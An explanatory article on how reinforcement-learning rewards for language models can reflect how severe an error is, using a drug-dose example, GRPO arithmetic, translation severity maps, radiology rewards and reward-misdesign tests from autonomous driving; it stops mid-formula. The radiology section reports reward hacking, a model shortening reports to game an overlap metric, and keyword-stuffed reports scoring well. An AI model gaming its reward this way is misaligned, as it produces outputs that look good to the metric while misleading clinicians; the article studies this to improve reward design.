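# How training rewards can reflect the severity of a model's errors

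## Rewards, errors and what makes one error worse than another

In AI training, a reward is a number that scores one output of a model. Training adjusts the model so that its outputs earn higher rewards on average. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use rewards in the later stages of training, after the model has learned to continue text from a large collection of documents. The simplest reward has one value for a right answer and another for a wrong one. People judge errors more finely, and consider a misplaced decimal point in a prescription much worse than a slightly rounded figure. The severity of an error is how bad it is in the judgement of the people who would use the output or be affected by it. It is difficult to design a reward that reflects this judgement, and to get the model to learn the judgement from the reward.

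Suppose a nurse asks a model for the dose of a drug, and the correct dose is 500 mg. If the model answers "495 mg", the patient will almost certainly never notice the difference. If it answers "5,000 mg", the patient gets a tenfold overdose. If it answers "I don't know", the nurse looks the dose up. A right-or-wrong reward gives all three answers the same score because none of them is correct.

### How a reward trains a model

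*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the method with the example of a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and over many trials it learns to heat the room when the room is cold. Language models are trained in a similar loop. The model receives a prompt, such as the question about the dose, and produces several outputs, which can differ because it picks each next piece of text partly by chance. A scoring procedure gives each output a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the loop repeats with new prompts.

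Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. What training tries to increase is the expected reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big]$$

Here π is the policy and J(π) is its expected reward. x is a prompt from the training set D, y is the policy's output, drawn from the distribution π(· | x), and r(x, y) is the reward for that output. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over outputs, weighted by their probabilities.

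Suppose the policy answers a single prompt with "500 mg", the correct dose, 70 percent of the time, "495 mg" 15 percent, "5,000 mg" 5 percent and "I don't know" 10 percent. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the expected reward is 0.70. If the four answers instead earn 1, 0.8, −1 and 0.4, the expected reward is 0.81, but the total matters less than which changes in the policy would raise it. If the policy said "I don't know" whenever it would have recommended the overdose, its expected reward would rise to 0.88 under the graded rewards. The right-or-wrong reward would stay at 0.70, so training on it would not encourage the change.

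Most developers also subtract a penalty from this objective when the model drifts from the one they started with. They do this because, as Lambert explains, a policy trained on reward alone can over-optimize, meaning that its score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving.

Rewards come from rules or from reward models. When a task has a checkable answer, a rule can compare the model's answer with the known one, or run the model's code. Otherwise, developers train a reward model, a separate model that predicts an output's reward from human or automated judgements. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how DeepSeek combined the two in its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. An early stage used only rules, which checked accuracy, format and consistency of language. A later stage, once the model's reasoning was solid, added reward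 models for helpfulness and safety. A rule that checks for an exact match with "500 mg" gives every other answer the same reward, so any finer grading has to come from a better rule or from people.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. A person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, and the Bradley-Terry model connects such choices to rewards:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_j - r_i}}$$

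P(i ≻ j) is the probability that people prefer output i to output j, rᵢ and rⱼ are the rewards of the two outputs, and e is the constant 2.718… The formula is the logistic function, which turns any gap between the two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. To fit the reward model, developers find the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the gap between two rewards enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

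The gap therefore measures how consistently people prefer one output to the other, not how much worse the other output is. If every annotator picks "500 mg" over "495 mg" in one comparison and over "5,000 mg" in another, the two sets of choices give the same information about the size of the gap. Asking the annotators to compare "495 mg" with "5,000 mg" directly would establish which error is worse, but not by how much.

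Once the outputs have rewards, an algorithm has to convert them into changes to the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and computes an advantage for each, which is a measure of how much better the output did than the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

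G is the number of outputs in the group, rᵢ is the reward of output number i, and Âᵢ is its advantage. The numerator is the reward minus the group's mean, and the denominator is the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that mean. A positive advantage makes an output more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero doesn't change its likelihood. All the text in an output receives the same advantage, so one wrong digit counts against the whole answer.

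*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 outputs. A group of four, one for each answer about the dose, is small enough to show the arithmetic in a table.

| Answer | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "500 mg" | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.90 |
| "495 mg" | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| "5,000 mg" | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −1.66 |

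With the right-or-wrong reward, training pushes "495 mg" down exactly as hard as the overdose. With the graded reward, it pushes down only the overdose. In the graded column, "495 mg" has a positive advantage because the overdose lowers the group's mean to 0.3, so this update makes a wrong answer more likely. If the other three answers in the group were all "500 mg", the advantage of "495 mg" would be negative.

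Some evidence suggests that a signal with more than two levels helps training. *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO did better on two mathematics benchmarks than a method that reinforces all correct answers equally and does not penalize incorrect ones. It attributes the gain to GRPO reinforcing and penalizing answers by different amounts. But the reward model in that experiment had learned from right-or-wrong labels, so its scores reflected how likely an answer was to be correct, not how much damage a wrong one would do.

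### Severity and closeness

How closely the text of a wrong answer resembles the right one is not a reliable measure of how bad the error is. In the dose example, "5,000" differs from "500" only by an extra zero and a comma, whereas "495" does not match "500" in a single digit. A score that counted matching characters would therefore rate the overdose as the better of the two errors.

Numerical distance does better here, since 5 mg is closer than 4,500 mg to the correct dose of 500 mg. But it doesn't work across different drugs, because a 20 percent error may be harmless for one and dangerous for another whose effective and toxic doses are close together. It also can't score "I don't know", which isn't a number. How bad that answer is depends on whether the nurse has a reference book at hand and time to check it.

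Translators have worked with graded errors for more than a decade and have reached a similar position. In their main scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), evaluators mark each error in a text and grade its severity. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes consequences that range from minor misunderstandings to serious legal, financial or health-related harm. *Preliminary Stage*, part of a tutorial on the scheme, adds that an error may be critical in one project and minor in another, and concludes that no single metric can suit every translation. An error's severity therefore depends on how the text is used. Writing "495 mg" is a trivial slip at the bedside but might be a serious one in a factory's calibration record.

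From here on, a near miss is an output that is wrong but whose consequences are close to those of a correct one, such as "495 mg". Hospitals and safety engineers use the term to mean almost the opposite. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), defines a near miss as an unsafe situation that differs from a preventable injury only in its outcome, because luck or early detection spared the patient. The definition in *Patient Safety Definitions*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), is narrower and includes only events that never reached the patient, such as a dispensing error that a nurse discovers in time. If the nurse hands over the wrong medicine and the patient refuses it, IHI calls that an incident. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) acknowledges that definitions vary and defines a near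 miss as an act that could have harmed the patient but did not, whether through chance, prevention or mitigation.

A "5,000 mg" answer that a nurse catches before anyone prepares the dose is a near miss by any of these definitions, but it is never one in the sense used here, even if the patient escapes harm.

Whoever sets a training reward has to grade an answer by what would probably follow if someone relied on it, because the reward must arrive within the training loop, where there is no patient. Medical reporting schemes, by contrast, tend to grade an error by what happened afterwards. Medical Algorithms' *NCCMERP Categories for Medication Errors* reproduces one such scale, from a US council on medication errors. Category B covers an error that did not reach the patient, C one that reached the patient without harm, F temporary harm with a hospital stay, G permanent harm, H a near-death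 event, and the last category death. The same "5,000 mg" could end up in category B on a careful ward and in F or worse on an overstretched one.

### Ranks, gaps and ratios

The lettered scale ranks errors but doesn't show how far apart they are. The step from B to C and the step from F to G may differ in size, which matters a great deal when computing an average.

The standard account of the problem comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Stevens proposed that there are several kinds of measurement, and that the kind determines which calculations make sense.

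An ordinal scale records only rank. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a harder mineral scratches a softer one. Any other set of numbers would work as well if it kept the same order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal gaps stand for equal differences, but the zero is set by convention. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another.

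A drug dose is measured on a ratio scale, so 5,000 mg is ten times 500 mg in any unit. The severity of a wrong dose can't be read off that ratio, because giving ten times too much does not make the error ten times as bad as another. If people can only rate an error as minor, major or critical, their ratings form an ordinal scale.

Expected reward, however, is an average, so it depends on the gaps between reward values. Stevens held that, strictly speaking, researchers should not compute means on an ordinal scale, and that such means are wrong to the extent that the real gaps between ranks are unequal. He conceded that researchers routinely compute them, often with useful results.

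A reward for graded errors therefore needs an interval scale. It has to settle how the step from major to critical compares with the step from minor to major. It does not need more than that. If a developer multiplies every reward by the same positive number a and adds a constant b, each policy's expected reward goes from J to aJ + b, and the order of the policies stays as it was. (The penalty for drifting from the starting model complicates this slightly, since larger rewards weigh more heavily against it.)

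### Exchange rates

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about doses, and a pharmacist grades the errors. Model A makes 10 minor errors, 2 major ones and no critical ones. Model B makes 2 minor errors, 1 major one and 3 critical ones of the "5,000 mg" kind. A developer needs a severity map, a table that gives each grade of error a penalty. One map sets the penalties at 1, 2 and 3. Another sets them at 1, 5 and 25, the default multipliers in *Preliminary Stage* for the three grades of translation error above "neutral".

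| | Minor | Major | Critical | Total penalty at 1, 2, 3 | Total penalty at 1, 5, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 82 |

On the 1-2-3 map, Model B is slightly better, with an average penalty of 0.13 per question against 0.14. On the 1-5-25 map, it is about four times worse, even though the models' answers are the same and both maps keep the pharmacist's order. Hand (1996) makes the general point in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* that a suitable relabelling of an ordinal scale can usually reverse the order of two groups' means, so the claim that one mean is larger has no empirical meaning.

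The two maps differ in their exchange rate, the number of minor errors that are penalized as much as one more serious error. One critical error is equivalent to 3 minor ones on the first map and 25 on the second. For major errors, the rates are 2 and 5. Penalties of 1, 2 and 3 imply that three slightly rounded doses are as bad as one tenfold overdose, a judgment few pharmacists would accept, even though the numbers look neutral. If the penalty for a major error stays at 2, the ranking of the two models reverses once the penalty for a critical error exceeds 3⅓. A right-or-wrong reward has an exchange rate of one because it penalizes all errors equally.

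Sometimes the exchange rate makes no difference. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the penalties of minor, major and critical errors, and count the errors cumulatively: N₁ for all errors, N₂ for those that are major or worse, N₃ for the critical ones. The total penalty is then

$$p_1 N_1 + (p_2 - p_1) N_2 + (p_3 - p_2) N_3$$

Every coefficient in this sum is positive as long as worse errors are penalized more. A model that is lower on all three counts therefore scores better under any such map. Model A has counts of 12, 2 and 0, and Model B has 6, 4 and 3. B makes fewer errors but A makes fewer bad ones, so which model scores better depends on the exchange rate.

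Many statisticians never accepted Stevens's restrictions. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who apply the scale types don't answer the classical criticisms of them. Hand sets out the main criticism, that anyone can do arithmetic on numbers, wherever they came from. He also describes an "operational" school of measurement, which defines a quantity by the procedure used to measure it. On that view, averaging severity scores is legitimate because severity is whatever the procedure yields.

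This describes training correctly. The algorithm averages whatever rewards a developer supplies, and the gaps between them affect training whether or not anyone thought about them. But the developer still has to decide how large the penalties should be. If the penalties define severity, they need some other justification, and a patient who has taken 5,000 mg has no reason to accept the definition. The choice is fairly explicit in MQM, where, as Lommel and colleagues describe it, the people who set up an evaluation choose the multipliers themselves.

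### Five views and three questions

There are five main views on how to set the rewards. One is to fix a penalty for each grade of error and apply it everywhere, much as MQM's default multipliers do. Another is to ask people how much better one answer is than another and build the strength of their preference into the reward. Some developers prefer a rubric, which is a weighted checklist written for each task. Others doubt that any number of minor errors should offset a disaster, and would put limits on the worst failures instead of assigning them penalties. The last view is to reward only correct answers and not grade the wrong ones. The choice depends largely on three questions of fact. The first is whether people and automated judges can grade severity reliably, which matters because two models with equal error rates can differ widely in how bad their errors are. The second is whether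 the size of a penalty still affects training, given that GRPO rescales every reward within its group. The third is whether models trained on graded rewards make less serious errors.

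## The case for a fixed penalty for each grade of error

Experts in many fields already grade errors. Translators mark them as minor, major or critical, hospitals sort medication errors into lettered categories, and radiologists consider a missed collapsed lung worse than a clumsy sentence. The simplest way to make a reward reflect severity is to assign each grade a fixed penalty, forming a severity map, and train on those penalties.

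A severity map, which assigns a fixed penalty to each grade of error, fits on one line and penalizes the same grade equally in every prompt. It uses distinctions that a profession has spent years refining. Experts also tend to mark where an error is, so a developer can apply the penalty only to the words that are wrong. GRPO penalizes the whole answer for one wrong digit, whereas penalizing only the digit would leave the rest about as likely as before. People grade too slowly to work inside a training loop, but programs that imitate their grading are fast enough.

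Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, because translators had numbers ready to use.

### Where the translators' numbers come from

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, explain in detail how they chose their MQM multipliers. The Google researchers wanted a better way to compare translation systems. Professional translators marked errors in machine and human translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. They highlighted up to five errors per segment (roughly a sentence), choosing the worst five if there were more, and labelled each error's category and severity.

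To turn the marks into scores, the researchers fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. The MQM standard recommended 10. For each weight, they resampled the data to see how stable the system ranking was, and they chose 5 as the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling the systems apart.

They made two exceptions. The penalty for a minor punctuation error is only 0.1, since it doesn't change the meaning and software can easily correct it. (Dropping the comma from "Let's eat, grandma" does change the meaning, so that is a major error with a penalty of 5.) After a pilot run, they also added a category called non-translation, for segments too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors. Its penalty is 25, the same as for five major errors and the worst score a segment can get.

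The scheme has no "critical" grade. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because its definition often depends on context, and they expected translators to distinguish critical errors from major ones very subjectively. A translation error that turned 500 mg into 5,000 mg would therefore receive a 5-point penalty, the same as one that merely confuses the reader.

The 5 doesn't measure harm either. The researchers picked it because it ranked systems well, and the exact value made little difference, since ranking the systems by their major errors alone gave almost the same order as the full score. The best German machine system, for instance, had the lowest scores of any machine for both major and minor errors, so it would have ranked first among the machines with any weights. But a weight can have a large effect in training, even if it hardly affects the ranking of ten finished systems, because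 the model adjusts to it over thousands of updates.

### From marked errors to rewards

*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) is the most direct test of the fixed-penalty view. It uses xCOMET instead of human annotators. xCOMET is a program that marks the errors in a translation and, following MQM, grades each one as minor, major or critical.

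During training, the model translates a sentence, and xCOMET marks the stretches of text that contain errors. A severity map then gives each word in a marked stretch the reward for that stretch's grade of error, and gives all other words the reward for correct text. The model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token gets the reward of the word it belongs to. The Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm then makes each token more or less likely according to its own advantage, and limits how far any one update can move the policy.

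The researchers' own map assigns 8 to correct text, 4 to a minor error, 2 to a major one and 1 to a critical one. Suppose the source text prescribes 500 mg and the model writes "Take 5,000 mg twice daily". If xCOMET marks "5,000" as critical, the five words get 8, 1, 8, 8 and 8. A single score for the sentence would penalize "Take" and "daily" along with the wrong number.

Ramos and colleagues tried this on three models: NLLB, a 1.3-billion-parameter dedicated translation model; Tower, a 7-billion-parameter language model specialized for translation; and Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter general language model from Google. The training data held 242,000 English–French examples and 42.3 million English–German ones, though training stopped once the rewards levelled off. Each model first had supervised training on human translations. The table compares the models at that point with the results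 of two kinds of further training, one using a single xCOMET score per sentence and the other using graded rewards per token. The figures are scores from COMET22, another automatic metric, and higher is better.

| Model and test set | Supervised only | One score per sentence | Graded rewards per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, English to German (2018) | 87.18 | 87.18 | 88.27 |
| NLLB, German to English (2018) | 87.22 | 87.21 | 87.91 |
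| NLLB, English to French (2017) | 86.01 | 86.03 | 87.17 |
| NLLB, French to English (2017) | 88.22 | 88.30 | 88.46 |
| NLLB, English to German (2024) | 65.20 | 65.50 | 66.43 |
| Tower, English to German (2024) | 72.18 | 72.73 | 74.66 |
| Gemma 2, English to German (2024) | 69.86 | 70.82 | 71.12 |

The graded rewards did best in every row, by slight to fairly large margins. Neither severity grades nor token-level rewards were enough on their own. When the researchers averaged the graded marks into one score per sentence, the result on the first test set was only 87.10, slightly below the supervised model. Token rewards from BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation, reached 87.15.

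COMET22 is closely related to the metric that supplied the rewards, so a model could learn to score higher on both without translating better. The human evaluations are a better guide to translation quality, but their results are less clear. In the first, two professional translators scored 200 translations from the 2018 English–German test on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Translations by | First translator | Second translator |
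|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Model trained on better and worse pairs | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Model with one score per sentence | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Model with graded rewards per token | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Translators scored both kinds of reward above supervised training. The two were nearly tied, with the cruder reward slightly ahead on average, at 62.2 against 61.5, even though the graded rewards led by about one point on COMET22 on the same test set.

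The second evaluation used Tower on the 2024 test set, with 50 texts from each of several length bands. The graded rewards averaged 82.6, 2.3 points above the sentence-level reward. The gap was wider for longer texts, which makes sense because a single score for a long passage carries little information about which words were wrong. But this reasoning supports marking where the errors are, and it would hold even if every error carried the same penalty.

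### Five severity maps

To test whether the numbers in the map matter, Ramos and colleagues trained NLLB on English to French with five maps. The first was their own. The second was binary, with the same penalty for every error. The third used the MQM multipliers of 1, 5 and 25, with 25 for critical errors, whereas Freitag and colleagues had used 25 for garbled segments. The last two were reversed versions of the first and third, with the signs and order of the numbers changed so that correct text still earned the most.

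The exchange rates in the table are between minor and critical errors, where an error's penalty is the reward lost compared with correct text.

| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | Exchange rate | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, no map | – | – | – | – | – | 86.01 |
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 85.87 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 25 | 85.97 |
| Researchers' own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 87.17 |
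| Own, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 7 | 85.90 |
| MQM, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 82.20 |

Only one of the five maps beat the supervised model on this metric. The MQM map, whose numbers come from the translation profession, did no better than skipping the extra training and only 0.10 points better than the binary map, which ignores severity. If the simplest fixed-penalty view were right, and experts' numbers could go straight into the reward, the MQM map should have beaten the binary map by more.

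The most successful map in the experiment comes closer to discouraging errors of any kind than to discouraging the worst ones in particular. Its largest step, 4 points, is between correct text and a minor error, and its smallest, 1 point, is between a major error and a critical one. A critical error carries only 1.75 times the penalty of a minor one, so two minor errors carry a larger total penalty than one critical error.

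Ramos and colleagues explain the results by arguing that gradual steps between rewards help the model learn and abrupt ones destabilize it. This fits the poor result of the reversed MQM map, where the reward falls from 25 to 5 at the first minor error. But it doesn't explain why the reversed version of their own map ended up slightly below the supervised model, since its steps of 1, 2 and 4 are just as gradual as the original's 4, 2 and 1.

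Another candidate is length. When rewards go to individual words, a map also determines how the total changes with each added word, whether or not its author intended that. If a flawless nine-word translation gains a tenth word that is a critical error, the total under the winning map rises from 72 to 73, so the model earns more by adding the error than by stopping. Under the MQM map the total falls from 0 to −25, but no translation can score above 0, and an empty page also scores 0. The reversed version of the winning map is harsher still, since every word subtracts at least one point and the shortest output scores highest.

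An all-positive map might therefore have helped by discouraging omissions, which this method handles poorly because a missing word has no token to carry a penalty. If a translation drops the sentence "Do not exceed the stated dose", the MQM map deducts nothing, whereas the winning map withholds the 8 points that each missing word would have earned. But the reversed MQM map is never negative either, and it performed worst. PPO also measures each reward against a learned expectation, which weakens the incentive to add or drop words. Ramos and colleagues note that PPO's limits on updates help against length bias. The comparison reports quality scores but not output lengths, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from discouraging omissions.

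The map also distorts the relative penalties for minor and critical errors by the way it spreads rewards over words. Under the winning map, the penalty is 12 points for a minor error that covers three words and 7 points for a critical error in one word. An awkward phrase can therefore be penalized more than a wrong dose, and dangerous errors in doses, dates and negations are often very short.

One odd result is that the French translations fell from 67.59 to about 60 on chrF, a metric that counts shared sequences of characters, under every map, including the binary one. The researchers suggest that token-level training gives less weight to character-level accuracy, but the same training left chrF almost unchanged in the German experiments.

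The main gap in the comparison's evidence on severity is that every figure is an average of overall quality. Ramos and colleagues don't count critical errors separately for any map, and the human evaluators gave overall scores. A model that made fewer minor errors and slightly more critical ones could have produced the same 87.17.

### Radiology reports

Radiology should be a better test because its errors range from misplaced adjectives to missed findings that can be fatal. Yet most rewards for models that write radiology reports don't grade errors by severity.

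*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (2022) introduced the RadGraph reward, a common starting point. A program extracts clinical entities and the relations between them from both the generated report and a radiologist's reference report. The reward is an F-score that measures the overlap between the two sets, so it is high only when the generated report contains most of the reference's items and few others. Each extracted item counts once, so leaving out a collapsed lung lowers the reward no more than leaving out a slightly enlarged heart.

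In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues trained a chest X-ray model with GRPO on several rewards. With the RadGraph reward, the average report shrank from 207 characters to 93. The RadGraph score rose from 19.0 to 20.1, but almost everything else got worse. A score for identifying 14 standard chest conditions fell from 49.0 to 34.1, and GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to look for clinically significant errors, fell from 29.1 to 23.5. The researchers call this a strong sign of reward hacking. When they used RadCliQ, a composite that combines RadGraph with other measures, the condition score rose to 57.0 and GREEN to 32.7, and reports averaged 171 characters.

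Presumably the short reports raised their overlap scores by keeping the statements most likely to match and dropping the rest, which is a bad way to read an X-ray. The same reward can also fail in the opposite direction. *REVA-PO* (2026) describes reports that string together common medical keywords in no sensible order and still score higher than a readable, more useful report.

Heavier weights for dangerous findings would make leaving findings out less rewarding, because failing to mention a collapsed lung would carry a larger penalty. They might make over-reporting worse, since listing every dangerous condition would then bring a higher reward. A severity map only changes the weights within a scoring method and doesn't remove any loopholes in the method itself.

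Several recent systems use unequal weights, but the weights usually reflect something other than severity. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) gives more weight to findings that are underrepresented in the data. Rarity is a poor proxy for severity, because some rare findings are harmless and some common ones can be fatal. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to informative words such as "effusion" than to stock phrases such as "There is". These weights multiply the advantage of the whole report, so they determine which words change most after a good or bad score, but the score itself still treats all 14 conditions alike.

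Du, Yang and Li (2025), in *Radiology Workflow-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Medical Report Generation*, treat critical cases differently from routine ones. Before training, they ask GPT-4o whether each reference report describes any abnormal, pathological or clinically significant finding, and they label the report critical if it does. For critical cases, they cut the permitted size of each policy update to a quarter, which they compare to a radiologist's caution when documenting a serious finding. In effect, the model learns more slowly from its errors on serious cases than from those on routine ones, which is close to the opposite of a heavier penalty. The label is also so broad that a long-healed rib fracture, being an abnormal finding, would count as critical along with a collapsed lung. A later version of the work, renamed RadHiera, is closer to the fixed-penalty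 view because it gives critical conditions heavier weights in the reward itself.

### What a set of penalties implies

The main objection to fixed penalties is that people who choose them by hand tend not to notice what those penalties imply. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised a simple test that exposes such oversights and applied it to published rewards for training self-driving cars.

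The test needs three outcomes: a bad one A, a safe one B and a good one C. For a car, A is a trip that ends in a crash halfway, B is staying parked and C is arriving. Write G for the total reward of an outcome. Somewhere between certain failure and certain success there is a probability of success p at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as the safe option:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

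The reward favours driving if the car's chance of arriving is higher than p, the indifference point, and staying put if it is lower. People can then ask whether they would accept the same risk.

One of the rewards was for crossing an intersection. The car lost 0.01 points every fifth of a second, lost 10 for a collision and gained 1 for getting across. A successful crossing took about 4 seconds and earned 0.8. A crash halfway earned −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit earned −1. Trying to cross and waiting have the same expected reward when the probability of crossing safely is 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. A car that crashes on almost one attempt in six therefore earns the same average reward as a car that waits.

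To compare such figures with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted them into distances:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times L$$

L is the length of the route in kilometres. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips for each crash, and the half accounts for the crash happening midway. The intersection route was about 20 metres long, so the reward tolerates one collision every 0.11 km. The most cautious reward they tested tolerates one every 1.02 km. By their estimate, that rate is about 2,000 times that of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

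Those were the two best results. The test covered nine rewards, and the other seven gave a higher total to a trip that ends in a crash than to staying parked, so they had no indifference point. (One of the seven was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.) The usual cause was a small reward that kept accumulating. In one case the car could earn about 5 points for its speed every tenth of a second and lost 10 for a collision, so a fifth of a second of good driving roughly offset a crash. The winning translation map has the same feature, since it subtracts 7 points for a critical error and adds 8 for one more correct word.

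Probably none of the designers would have defended these trade-offs. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they chose their rewards had adjusted the numbers by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Ranking severity maps by the scores of the models they produce encourages the same trial and error.

The test carries over to severity maps easily. Let the safe option be a certain minor error, such as answering "495 mg", and let the gamble be an answer that is either exactly right or a critical error. The highest risk q of a critical error at which the gamble is still worth taking is

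$$q = \frac{r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{minor}}}{r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{critical}}}$$

where each r is the reward for that grade. This is just 1 divided by the exchange rate. For the MQM map it comes to 4 percent. For the map that won the translation experiment it is 4/7, or 57 percent, which means that a model would do better to accept an even chance of a tenfold overdose than to be 5 mg out. Even 4 percent is far too high for a hospital.

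The graded rewards used earlier for the dose question (1 for the correct dose, 0.4 for "I don't know", −1 for the overdose) don't pass either. With "I don't know" as the safe option, the indifference point is 0.7, so guessing earns more reward on average whenever the risk of an overdose is below 30 percent. If a hospital would accept a risk of one in a thousand, the reward for an overdose would have to be −599. Few people would think to choose a penalty that large without doing the calculation, and −1 looks sensible next to a reward of 1.

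A practical argument for mild penalties is that a model fails often early in training, and if failure is penalised very heavily, its best available policy is to do nothing. A car stays parked, and a language model might answer "I don't know" to everything. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting from a better policy, or using a collision penalty that starts small and grows to its proper value as the driving improves. The algorithm also affects whether a penalty of −599 would have close to its nominal effect, since GRPO rescales rewards.

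Supporters of fixed penalties can also reply that Knox and colleagues were able to expose these trade-offs because the rewards were explicit numbers. A pharmacist who knows nothing about machine learning could check a severity map the same way in a few minutes and ask for a different number. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons also makes trade-offs, but people have to look for them by testing the model on examples, and they may not choose the right ones.

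I find this reply persuasive as far as it goes, though explicit numbers help only if developers publish them.

Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers behind nine of the ten driving papers they examined most closely, because only one paper described its training set-up in full.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every consequence in money, so that the relative weights come from figures people have already argued over rather than from a designer's intuition. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, and agencies use such values to weigh costs against small risks of death. A hospital could price the harm from a wrong dose in a similar way, although designers would still have to use their judgement for consequences that nobody has priced.

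They also advise designers to keep the true reward, which measures what people want, separate from any extra rewards that only make learning easier, and to report a model's results on both. This distinction matters for the translation results because 8, 4, 2 and 1 may be good values for training a model to translate but bad ones for judging whether it translates safely. Ramos and colleagues could have had translators mark the errors of all five trained models and scored those errors at 1, 5 and 25, which would have shown whether the map with the best average also produced the fewest critical errors.

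## The case for asking people how much worse one answer is

A severity map depends on the judgement of whoever writes it, and the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined show how wrong that judgement can be. Another view is that the sizes should come from the people who judge the outputs. Annotators who only pick the better of two outputs give ordinal feedback, which is the same whether the worse output contains a typo or a lethal dose. Supporters of this view want cardinal feedback, which also records the size of the difference. A developer could collect it by asking annotators how much better the chosen output is.

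### Agreement is not severity

The reward gaps in the Bradley-Terry model reflect only how often people agree. Turned around, its formula gives the gap between outputs i and j from the share P of people who prefer i:

$$r_i - r_j = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

When 99 percent of annotators prefer the better output, the reward gap is about 4.6, whether the worse output is a letter with a typo or advice to take a tenfold overdose. Hardly anyone sincerely prefers either mistake, so the remaining 1 percent mostly reflects annotators who misread the question or clicked the wrong button.

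Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same argument, using a spelling error and dangerous medical advice as examples. They add that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of outputs, so there is no percentage to put into the formula. A reward model can only estimate that percentage by generalizing from similar pairs.

Agreement is still a fair guide to small differences. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models from Meta, annotators chose the better of two responses and then graded their preference, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". On the safety test set, Meta's safety reward model matched the annotators' choice in 94.3 percent of the "significantly better" pairs and 55.3 percent of the "negligibly better" ones. The annotators also agreed with one another more often when the responses were further apart. But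 people already agree almost completely that a response with a plain typo is worse than one without it, so agreement can rise only slightly for more serious errors.

Bradley-Terry predictions are also unstable in that range. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) work out how two preferences in the model determine a third. If p is the probability of preferring the output in the first subscript to the one in the second, the odds multiply:

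$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}} \times \frac{p_{kj}}{1-p_{kj}}$$

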